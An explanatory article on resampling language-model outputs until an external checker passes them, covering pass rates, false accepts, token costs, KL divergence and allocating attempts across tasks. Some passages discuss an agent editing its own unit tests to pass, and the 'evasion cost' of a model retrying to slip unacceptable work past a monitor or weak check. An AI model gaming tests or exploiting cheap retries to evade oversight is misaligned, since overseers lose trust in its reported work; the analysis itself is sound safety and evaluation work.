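# How far the cost of rejection sampling limits passing an external checker

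## What is resampling until a check passes?

Resampling until a check passes is a way of getting acceptable work out of an unreliable source. Someone draws an output, tests it, and if it fails, discards it and draws another. The method suits language models because the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run, so a model that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. Testing an answer is also often much less work than producing one. The drawback is the number of attempts it can take. A system that can keep trying will usually pass eventually, either with good work or with bad work that the test misses.

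For example, a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to rewrite a slow function. The programmer supplies unit tests, small programs that call the function on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent writes a version and runs the tests, two of which fail, so it writes another. The fourth version passes every test and the agent stops. The agent is the *generator*, and each version is an *attempt*. The tests are the *checker*, a term for anything outside the generator that accepts, rejects or scores an output. The *stopping rule* might be "stop at the first pass, or give up after ten versions".

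Commercial coding tools work this way. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, recommends giving the agent a check it can run, so that it iterates until the check passes. A user can also install a script that keeps the agent from finishing while the check fails, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) suggests putting a cap in the instruction, such as "stop after 5 tries". For the agent Codex, OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a budget limit, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) has an example loop that stops after two rounds without progress.

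The usual calculation for retries assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, which is only approximately true of coding agents. In Claude Code's goal mode, a second model reads the conversation after each turn and returns a verdict with a short reason, which Anthropic says the agent uses as guidance for its next turn. Later attempts therefore draw on more information than the first, but earlier failures can also make them worse. The *Best practices* guide warns that failed approaches clutter the agent's working memory, and advises starting afresh after two failed corrections.

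The checker must also be outside the generator's control. The agent in *TDD-Agent* (2026) writes its own unit tests, runs its code against them for up to ten rounds, and may revise both the tests and the code. A generator that can edit the tests can pass more easily by changing them than by writing a better function, so we learn little about such a setup by counting attempts.

### Accepting, ranking and training

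*Rejection sampling* means drawing attempts until the checker accepts one, then returning it. The name comes from computational statistics, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A statistician who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and keeps only the draws that pass a test. The accepted outputs are the generator's ordinary outputs with the rejected ones removed. So if attempts at a given task are independent, an output that passes on attempt 50 is, on average, as good as one that passes on attempt 1.

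*Best-of-n* means drawing a fixed number of attempts, n, and returning the one with the highest score. It always returns something, even when all n attempts are bad. With best-of-n, extra attempts do change what is returned, because the top score among 1,000 attempts is generally more extreme than the top score among ten. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same distinction between verification, which judges each candidate separately against a criterion, and ranking, which picks the best of several.

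*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzes how this difference affects quality. Under accept/reject checking, the probability that an accepted output is correct equals the share of correct outputs among all those the checker would accept. Under top-score selection with many attempts, the probability depends on how often outputs at the very top of the score range are correct. Which probability is higher depends on the checker and has to be measured.

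Many checkers can be used either to pass or fail candidates or to rank them, since a cutoff turns any score into a verdict. The olympiad mathematics system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses its grades both ways. Two models each grade every candidate proof eight times, and the search stops only if all 16 judgments give a proof full marks. If no proof achieves that, the system can still submit one with a high average grade as a fallback.

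Neither procedure alters the generator, but training does. The term "rejection sampling" can be confusing here because people who train chat models often use it for a training method. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers drew K answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers. They ran this selection only with their largest chat model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. In the terms above, this is best-of-n followed by training, and after the training even the model's first attempt comes from a different distribution.

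Uses of resampling differ mainly in how far anyone can trust the checker:

- In code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which can miss bugs.
- In formal mathematics it is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues call this an oracle, because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct (as a proof of the statement in the file, which a person may still have written down wrongly).
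- In question answering and planning, a second language model often acts as judge.
- Chat systems can rank candidate responses with a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.
- Developers of reasoning models also use checkers to select training data, by sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass.

### The rates, in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts at one task, and someone knows the truth about each of them.

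| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable attempts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Unacceptable attempts | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come straight from these counts:

- The *correct rate* p is the probability that one attempt is truly acceptable: 200/1,000 = 0.20.
- The *true accept rate* t is the probability that the checker accepts an acceptable attempt: 180/200 = 0.90.
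- The *false accept rate* f is the probability that it accepts an unacceptable one: 40/800 = 0.05.
- The *pass rate* s is the probability that it accepts any given attempt: 220/1,000 = 0.22. In general s = tp + f(1 − p), which here is 0.18 + 0.04.
- *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that are truly acceptable: tp/s = 180/220, or about 0.82.

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n attempts is truly acceptable. For independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, so with p = 0.2, three attempts give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 and ten give 0.89. Coverage doesn't depend on the checker, so it can be much higher than the rate at which an acceptable attempt is selected. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Iyengar reports that repeated sampling from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98% coverage, while accuracy from submitting the most common answer stays near 43%.

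The false accept rate, f, is easily confused with the share of accepted work that is bad. In the table, the first is 5% and the second is 18% (40 of 220). A published "false-positive rate" can mean either. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 1.85%, based on 216 program repairs that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which has fuller tests, rejected four of them. The 1.85% is therefore the share of these accepted repairs that were bad, and f could be larger or smaller.

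Precision also depends on the generator. If the correct rate falls to 0.02 and the checker stays the same, 20 of 1,000 attempts are acceptable and 18 of those pass, but so do 49 of the 980 unacceptable ones. Precision drops from 82% to 27%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this reasoning to training data, arguing that when a model fails a problem many times before an answer passes, the problem is probably hard for it and the answer is more likely to be a false accept.

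The precision of a set of tests also depends on what "acceptable" means, so any precision figure should be reported with the standard used. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, with hidden tests for each. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests to tell the agents' patches apart from the reference patches, and these overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every original test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied a tougher standard. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR estimates that roughly half of those that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged, and the estimate allows for this inconsistency. They rejected some patches for code quality,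 which the tests do not measure.

False rejects only delay success if the checker accepts some correct solutions, but if it rejects all of them, t is zero and no number of retries gets good work through. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* notes that in its own search, a false reject delays work on a problem, while a false accept ends it with an invalid proof. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether checkers that reject every correct solution to a task occur in practice. They do, at least when language models write the checkers. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that in one batch of 222 generated checkers, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected everything on their task, right or wrong. These checkers accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections.

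Established benchmarks have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require implementation details that the task description never mentions, while others accept incomplete code because they barely exercise the requested feature. A single average for t or f can hide both kinds of faulty test.

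### Scores and distance

When a checker gives scores, the *proxy reward* is the score that selection or training optimizes, and the *gold reward* is the quality that the score is meant to measure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, express the true quality of an answer as the reward model's score plus an error. Even an error that is small on average can do damage, because picking the top score favours answers that the reward model overrates. The survey's examples are repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people judge to be poor. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

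Researchers usually compare selection methods by their *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far selection or training has moved the distribution of outputs from the original one. For selection, it is the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs returned. If a checker accepts one attempt in four, and always gives the same output the same verdict, then rejection sampling makes each accepted output four times as probable as before. The divergence is 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats with natural logarithms. If the checker accepts everything, the divergence is zero. KL divergence measures only the distance between the distributions, so a large value can accompany better or worse outputs. It also applies to best-of-n, even though best-of-n doesn't change the model.

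### Two situations with the same arithmetic

In the first situation, an honest user retries to get good work. The programmer with the slow function wants a correct version and sees every failed attempt as waste. They want the pass rate to be as high as possible, as long as precision does not drop.

In the second, unacceptable work gets through because the system allows retries. If all of a generator's attempts at some task are unacceptable, then p = 0 and the pass rate s equals f, which is one in twenty for the checker in the table. The checker rejects 95% of these attempts, but a loop that runs until something passes will still get one accepted. The *evasion cost* is the expected compute needed to get an unacceptable output accepted.

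The formula is the same whether the generator is a model trying to slip something past a monitor or an ordinary coding agent that cannot do the task and keeps producing plausible failures. The patches that METR's maintainers rejected came from ordinary agents, which had one try each. If those agents had retried their failures against the same tests, more such patches would presumably have passed.

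This is why the cost of attempts matters for safety as well as for budgets. A false accept rate of one in a million is strong protection if each attempt takes an hour on expensive hardware, but rather weak protection if attempts cost a fraction of a cent and nobody counts them. A stricter checker makes it more expensive to get bad work through, but it usually rejects more good work too, so honest users also need more attempts. When does the cost of attempts protect the check, so that passing unacceptable work takes more attempts than anyone will pay for while passing acceptable work stays affordable?

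## How many attempts does a pass cost?

The number of attempts needed for a pass depends mostly on the pass rate s, the probability that an attempt passes. Suppose for now that there is one task, that attempts are independent and that s never changes. Let m be the average number of attempts needed. The generator always makes at least one attempt. That attempt fails with probability 1 − s, and the generator then needs another m attempts on average. So m = 1 + (1 − s)m, which gives m = 1/s. If the checker accepts one attempt in 100, a pass takes 100 attempts on average.

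Some searches run much longer than the average of 1/s attempts. The first n attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so at s = 0.01 there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts produce nothing. The chance of failure falls to d when n reaches ln d / ln(1 − s), which is close to ln(1/d)/s when s is small. For d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3, so a user who wants to be 95% sure of a pass needs to allow for about three times the average, or 299 attempts at s = 0.01. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives the same expression for coverage, with the correct rate p in place of s. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many attempts, while a pass rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

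Under these assumptions, earlier failures don't change the expected number of attempts remaining. After 200 failures at s = 0.01, the search still needs 100 more attempts on average, the same as at the start. A cap on attempts limits the loss on any one task but doesn't reduce the average number of attempts per pass. With a cap of n, the generator makes (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s attempts on average and passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so the ratio is still 1/s attempts per pass.

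The formula also shows how hard it is to estimate s. A tester who sees 299 failures in a row can be 95% confident that s is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that a checker accepts fewer than one bad attempt in a million, the tester needs about 3 million bad attempts, all rejected. That is three times the average number needed to get one accepted if the rate were exactly one in a million.

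### The bill in dollars

Zhao and Ren use a simple accounting model: total cost = attempts × (generation + checking) + overhead, where overhead is the cost of coordinating the search. For a generation price, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $40 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) An attempt of 2,500 output tokens, perhaps a short function with some reasoning before it, then costs $0.10. The prompt adds little, because every attempt starts from the same one, and rereading a stored prompt costs $0.20 per million tokens. If checking is free and overhead is negligible, the bill looks like this:

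| Pass rate | Average attempts | Average cost | Attempts for 95% confidence | Cost for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $10 | 299 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 | about 30,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | $100,000 | about 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | $100 million | about 3 billion | $300 million |

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). That buys 24,000 attempts at ten cents each, enough for a 95% chance of at least one pass if the pass rate is about 1 in 8,000. At a rate of one in a million, a pass would take an average of 42 days of such spending, and at one in a billion it would take 114 years. A large AI company could pay the $100 million that a one-in-a-billion pass would cost on average, but few single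 outputs would be worth that much.

These figures scale with the length of an attempt. A coding agent that writes 250,000 tokens in a long session costs $10 per session at the same token price, so at a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, a pass costs $100,000 on average. The figures also depend on checking being free, which is realistic for unit tests but not for language-model judges. Iyengar assumes that a judge call costs the same as a generation. On that assumption, checking a proof could cost 16 times as much as writing it in the olympiad system that requires 16 favourable judgments of each proof.

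Checking costs also affect which generator is cheapest, because the average cost of a pass is (generation + checking)/s, where s is the pass rate. Suppose an attempt with a small model costs $0.01 and passes 1% of the time, while an attempt with a large model costs $0.20 and passes 10% of the time. If checking is free, a pass costs $1 with the small model and $2 with the large one. If each check costs $0.10, a pass costs $11 with the small model and $3 with the large one.

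*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the cost of repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests that make checking cheap. Five attempts per issue from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, at $0.0072 each, solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue from GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Smaller models do not always win. At equal computing budgets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

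### Token prices in 2026

Any dollar figure for a pass goes out of date quickly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, records that OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on June 26 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 on July 30. Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.1 and $40 for its successor, a 20% cut. OpenAI lists $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. A 2,500-token attempt can therefore cost anywhere from 0.3 cents with Luna to 12.5 cents with Astra, although the cheaper models will usually have lower pass rates on hard tasks.

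Market-wide indexes of token prices fell by about half during the year. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data firm Silicon Data had dropped below $1 per million tokens by October, 54% below its late-May peak. An index from the corporate-spending company Ramp, based on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, was 48% below its February peak. Part of the decline comes from customers moving to cheaper models, and part from long agent sessions, in which much of the input consists of stored tokens sold at a discount, so neither fall means that the same attempt now costs half as much.

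Researchers who try to correct for such shifts get very different answers:

- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year. Per completed task they stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens and this outweighed the cheaper tokens.
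- Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked what it costs to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks, and found that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In the example that Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for much less.

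For resampling, Roodman's measure seems closer to the right one, since a user who wants a fixed level of ability can switch to whichever model supplies it most cheaply. Zhu's per-task figure is a useful warning, though, because a cheaper token doesn't help much if each attempt uses more of them. (The trend in token use isn't all upward: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the November models as giving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.)

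The disagreement matters a lot for any protection that relies on attempts being expensive. If the cost of an attempt fell 13-fold a year and the pass rate stayed the same, the average cost of a one-in-a-billion pass would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in about 2.7 years. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, the same fall would take more than nine years, and on Zhu's per-task measure it would not happen.

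### The same cost in nats

KL divergence puts these costs on a logarithmic scale. The divergence was ln 4 nats for a checker that accepts one attempt in four, and by the same reasoning it is −ln s nats for any pass rate s. OpenAI states this result in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, written when GPT-3 was its main example of a language model. A pass at 1 in 100 costs 4.6 nats and one at 1 in a billion costs 20.7. Since the average number of attempts is 1/s, it equals e raised to the divergence, and each further nat multiplies the attempts by e, or about 2.7. (A checker that sometimes changes its verdict on the same output moves the distribution less for the same pass rate.)

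Best-of-n has no pass rate, so its formula needs a different derivation. Let u be the probability that a random attempt scores lower than a given output. For a single attempt, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts has a u below some value only if all n attempts do, which happens with probability u^n, so the probability density of the winner's u is n·u^(n−1). That density is also the factor by which selection has changed the output's probability. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and among winners ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

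KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. If every output got the same score, picking the best would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, for n = 64 it gives 3.2, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9. Once n is large, the second term is close to 1, so each further nat again multiplies the attempts by about e. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to reach the same distance. At ten cents an attempt, that is $6,000 per answer, and 11 nats would cost about $16,000. Rejection sampling reaches 10 nats with about 22,000 attempts on average. For large distances OpenAI typically used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, so developers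 pay for the shift during training rather than with every answer.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

Unlike the single task considered so far, benchmarks and real workloads contain many tasks with different pass rates, and the average can give a badly wrong idea of how many attempts they need. In Zhao and Ren's minimal example, a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its average pass rate is 1/2. If every task had that rate, two attempts at each would give 75% coverage, but in the example coverage stays at 50% however many attempts the model makes.

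Measured gaps can be larger. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts at each would solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of the problems at least once. The measured per-problem rates give a coverage of only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If it never solved those 44 and solved all the others equally often, coverage would be about 65%, so those 44 problems explain most of the gap. The table compares this case with three from Brown and colleagues, who drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. The column for equal tasks is 1 − (1 − average)^attempts.

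| Model and benchmark | Average success, one attempt | Attempts | Coverage if tasks were equal | Measured coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% | Iyengar |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | over 99% | 56% | Brown and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | over 99% | 57% | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 10,000 | about 86% | 7.1% | Brown and colleagues |

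These are old and mostly small models, and current ones would solve many of the same problems at the first attempt, but the pattern in the coverage curves is still worth knowing. Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When coverage is high, that logarithm nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so the unsolved share falls by a roughly fixed factor each time the number of attempts doubles. Halving it takes twice as many attempts if b = 1 and about ten times as many if b = 0.3.

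On a single task, the chance of failure falls by a fixed factor with every additional attempt, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data for a family of models on 128 MATH problems, and each problem did follow an exponential curve. The power law comes from the spread of difficulty across tasks. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any task with a correct rate well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved any task with a rate well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with a correct rate below 1/k.

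Suppose that near p = 0 the density of tasks behaves like C·p^(b−1). The share of tasks with p below 1/k is then (C/b)·k^(−b), a power law with exponent b. The exact calculation changes the constant from C/b to C·Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, but keeps the same exponent. A smaller b means that more tasks have p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an aggregate power law can arise only if the density has this shape near zero. They found the same pattern in data on attempts to get safety-trained models to break their rules, except for one model that broke its rules on every prompt within the sampling budget and so had no tail of hard cases.

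Sampling also reveals least about the hard tasks. With 100 attempts per task, we can't distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, but we can easily count the tasks with no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of success rates to the counts, including those zeros, and calculate the exponent from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve.

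I would still be careful with long extrapolations of this kind, since some tasks may have a rate of exactly zero.

Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests failed every problem, even with 10,000 attempts, and a smooth curve can't show whether another million would help. On MATH, by contrast, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 61% at ten attempts to 82.9% at 100 and 98.4% at 10,000. With enough attempts, it solved nearly all of the 44 problems on which a single attempt almost always failed.

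Switching to a different generator has limited benefit because different models can find the same problems hard. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies. Adding a second model raises coverage only if it does better on the tasks that the first one still fails.

### When to give up

A cap on attempts saved nothing per pass when the tasks were identical, but it can save a great deal when they differ in difficulty, because each failure is then evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half of the tasks have a pass rate of 1/2 and the rest have a pass rate of 1/1,000, and nobody knows which are which. The first attempt at a random task passes with probability 25%. After five failures, the task is almost certainly a hard one and the next attempt passes with probability 1.6%, so the money is much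 better spent on a task that hasn't been tried yet.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters when many tasks share one budget. Under the obvious policy of retrying each task until it passes, the average number of attempts per task is the average of 1/p, which the hardest tasks dominate. Three tasks with pass rates of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/10,000 take 2, 10 and 10,000 attempts on average. If difficulty follows the power-law tail with an exponent b below 1, the more common case in the measurements the paper cites, the average for a randomly chosen task is infinite. The number of solved tasks then grows only as the budget raised to the power b, so with b = 0.5, four times the budget solves twice as many tasks.

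Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at each task, drops the tasks that pass and sends the others to the back of the queue. While untried tasks remain, each attempt solves a task with probability equal to the average of p, so the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts. If the three kinds of task above were equally common, each solved task would take about five attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every attempt is at least as good as making more attempts before moving on, however difficulty varies across tasks. In their tests on coding, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, the method substantially reduced the attempts and dollars needed to reach a given coverage.

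The saving comes from leaving hard tasks unfinished. Completing all three example tasks still takes 10,012 attempts on average, regardless of the order in which they are made. The programmer with one slow function has no easier function to turn to, so a cap only sets how many attempts that function is worth.

Sometimes users have to assign attempts in advance, with no checker to show when a task is done. If p is the chance that a single attempt passes, one more attempt after the first k adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solved tasks. After ten attempts, this is 0.0005 for a task with p = 0.5, because the model has almost certainly solved it already. For p = 0.1 it is 0.035, and for p = 0.001 it is 0.001. The value peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), so the best allocation gives the most attempts to tasks of middling difficulty and none to those that are hopeless at the current budget. Giving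 every task enough attempts for, say, 95% confidence of a pass favours the hardest tasks instead, because the number needed is ln(1/d)/p, where d is the accepted chance of failure. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute among inputs and found at least 13 that favour the hardest inputs in some such way.

Bae measured the loss from ignoring this on stored samples from mathematics, coding and formal-proof benchmarks. The measurements were relative to the improvement that a perfect allocation would make over giving every task the same number of attempts. On benchmarks that the model mostly solved, the best published rule that favours hard tasks achieved at least half of that improvement, but on hard workloads it achieved at most 13%, even when Bae supplied the true pass rates.

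If a checker can confirm each success, the policy can adapt as it goes. Bae shows that when nothing distinguishes the tasks, it is best to take turns among the unsolved ones, which agrees with Meir and colleagues. Doing better requires a *prior*, an estimate of each task's pass rate made before the attempts begin. Bae took a prior from a related model's past runs on the same tasks and used Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible pass rate for each task from current beliefs and attempts the task with the highest draw. At an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%.

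Developers have such priors when they run the same benchmark on every new version of a model, but priors for new tasks are hard to get. Bae tried text features, difficulty ratings from a language model and samples from smaller models, which gained at most 1.7 percentage points on the hardest workloads. The experiments used mostly open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for current frontier models.

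Unequal pass rates can help someone who wants unacceptable work accepted, since one pass on any check may be enough. A thousand checks with an average false accept rate of one in a million could consist of 999 that never accept bad work and one that accepts one bad attempt in a thousand. At $0.10 per attempt, a pass costs an average of $100 for anyone who knows which check that is, rather than $100,000.

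## What gets through when the check makes mistakes?

An average of 1/s attempts buys a pass, but some passes are false accepts. Suppose again that attempts at one task are independent, and that a user submits the first attempt the checker accepts, or nothing if all n attempts fail. For attempt k to be the one submitted and also acceptable, the checker must reject the first k − 1 attempts, and attempt k must be both acceptable and accepted. That happens with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · tp. Summing over k from 1 to n gives

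chance of submitting acceptable work = (tp/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, tp/s, is the precision, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Extra attempts therefore raise the chance of success towards the precision but never beyond it. Iyengar proves this formula and a longer one for attempts from several generators. Iyengar also shows that the first formula holds when a user draws all n attempts before picking at random among those that passed.

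On a hard task with p = 0.01, a checker with t = 0.95 and f = 0.02 has a pass rate of 0.0095 + 0.0198 = 0.0293, so a pass takes about 34 attempts on average. The precision is 0.0095/0.0293, or 32%. About two-thirds of passes are wrong even though the checker rejects 98% of bad attempts, because bad attempts outnumber good ones 99 to 1.

| Attempts allowed | Acceptable work submitted | Unacceptable work submitted | Nothing passes | Coverage |
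|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 17.4% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| 34 | 20.6% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 64.1% | 5.1% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 67.6% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A thousand attempts would almost certainly include some acceptable work, but the search usually stops at a false accept before reaching any.

The odds that a pass is acceptable are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, so the checker affects precision only through the ratio t/f, which is 47.5 here. For 95% precision on this task, f would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000. The average number of attempts per pass would then rise from 34 to 100, because fewer unacceptable attempts would get through. On a task with p = 0.0001, the original checker would let through about 210 unacceptable pieces of work for every acceptable one.

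*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a given p and s, the share of passes that are wrong falls linearly as t − f grows. If the checker accepts good and bad work equally often, t − f is zero, and work that passes is no better on average than a first attempt.

### Small budgets and large budgets

Iyengar distinguishes two regimes. In the first, n·f is small, and resampling succeeds about as often as it would with a checker that never accepted bad work. With such a checker, f would be zero and the chance of success would be 1 − (1 − tp)^n. The real chance is lower by at most n·f. In the example, ten attempts succeed 8.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% if f were zero. At 100 attempts the gap is much larger, 31% compared with 62%.

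This describes how often good work comes out, and it can mislead anyone who has to deal with the bad work. Even with ten attempts, two thirds of the submissions that pass are wrong. A small budget is harmless only if a wrong submission is no worse than an empty one.

With a large budget, success approaches the ceiling. On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − s. Across many tasks, the gap can close more slowly, because success keeps rising on tasks where f is close to zero after it has levelled off on the rest. For example, Iyengar found that with the example tests that come with CodeContests problems, f was zero on most problems and high on a few.

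Majority voting also has a limit, which is why its accuracy stayed near 43% on MATH while coverage reached 98%. With enough samples, it succeeds on exactly the problems where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. On most of the other problems, the right answer appears somewhere among the 10,000 samples, but drawing more samples only makes it more certain that a wrong answer will win the vote.

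Results at small sample budgets are a poor guide to where the ceiling is. In one of Iyengar's tests, a simulated checker accepted 10% of wrong answers on average. A power law fitted to 32 samples per problem kept rising, and its predictions for budgets of up to 8,192 samples missed the true success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The success formula, fitted to the same samples, missed by an average of 1.9 points.

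Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain why extrapolation fails for checkers that give scores. The user chooses a cutoff score, and raising it lowers both t and f. The plot of t against f as the cutoff moves is the checker's ROC curve. A small budget only allows lenient cutoffs, so its results depend on the end of the curve where the checker accepts nearly everything, while a large budget allows very strict cutoffs, so its results depend on the other end. The shape of the curve at one end does little to constrain its shape at the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checkers can give identical accuracy at every budget up to some level and then diverge, with one rising to 100% and the other falling to zero. If the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, accuracy can't fall, but beyond that level it may still either stop improving immediately or climb to 100%. They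 saw a milder divergence on a grade-school maths question, where two checkers did equally well at first.

If some good work scores higher than all bad work, a high enough cutoff gives perfect precision with a finite amount of compute. Otherwise, t and f shrink towards zero together as the cutoff rises, and precision levels off at a value set by their ratio, however many attempts the user discards. Best-of-n with the same scores approaches the same limit but generally needs more compute to reach the same precision.

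The best cutoff also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar tested a language model as a checker of software patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, a cutoff of 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. On a labelled sample, the best policy was to use no checker with one attempt, a lenient cutoff with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

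### Weak models and thin tests

The argument that false accepts cap the gains from resampling language models comes from Stroebl and colleagues. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with a few unit tests per task. Those tests served as the checker, and they treated the much larger test suites in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions built by other researchers, as the truth. They compared models ranging from Cohere's small Command Light to GPT-4o, with at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They dropped tasks where the original tests rejected solutions that the extended suite passed, so t was effectively 1.

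In one task, the model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B's version also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the extended tests. Other false accepts mishandled unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs. False accepts also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as ignoring the naming convention in the prompt.

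The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. This limits how far a cheap model with many retries can replace an expensive one. With unlimited attempts, the weak model's accuracy equals its precision, the share of its passing solutions that are correct. If that is below the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, no number of retries closes the gap. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct.

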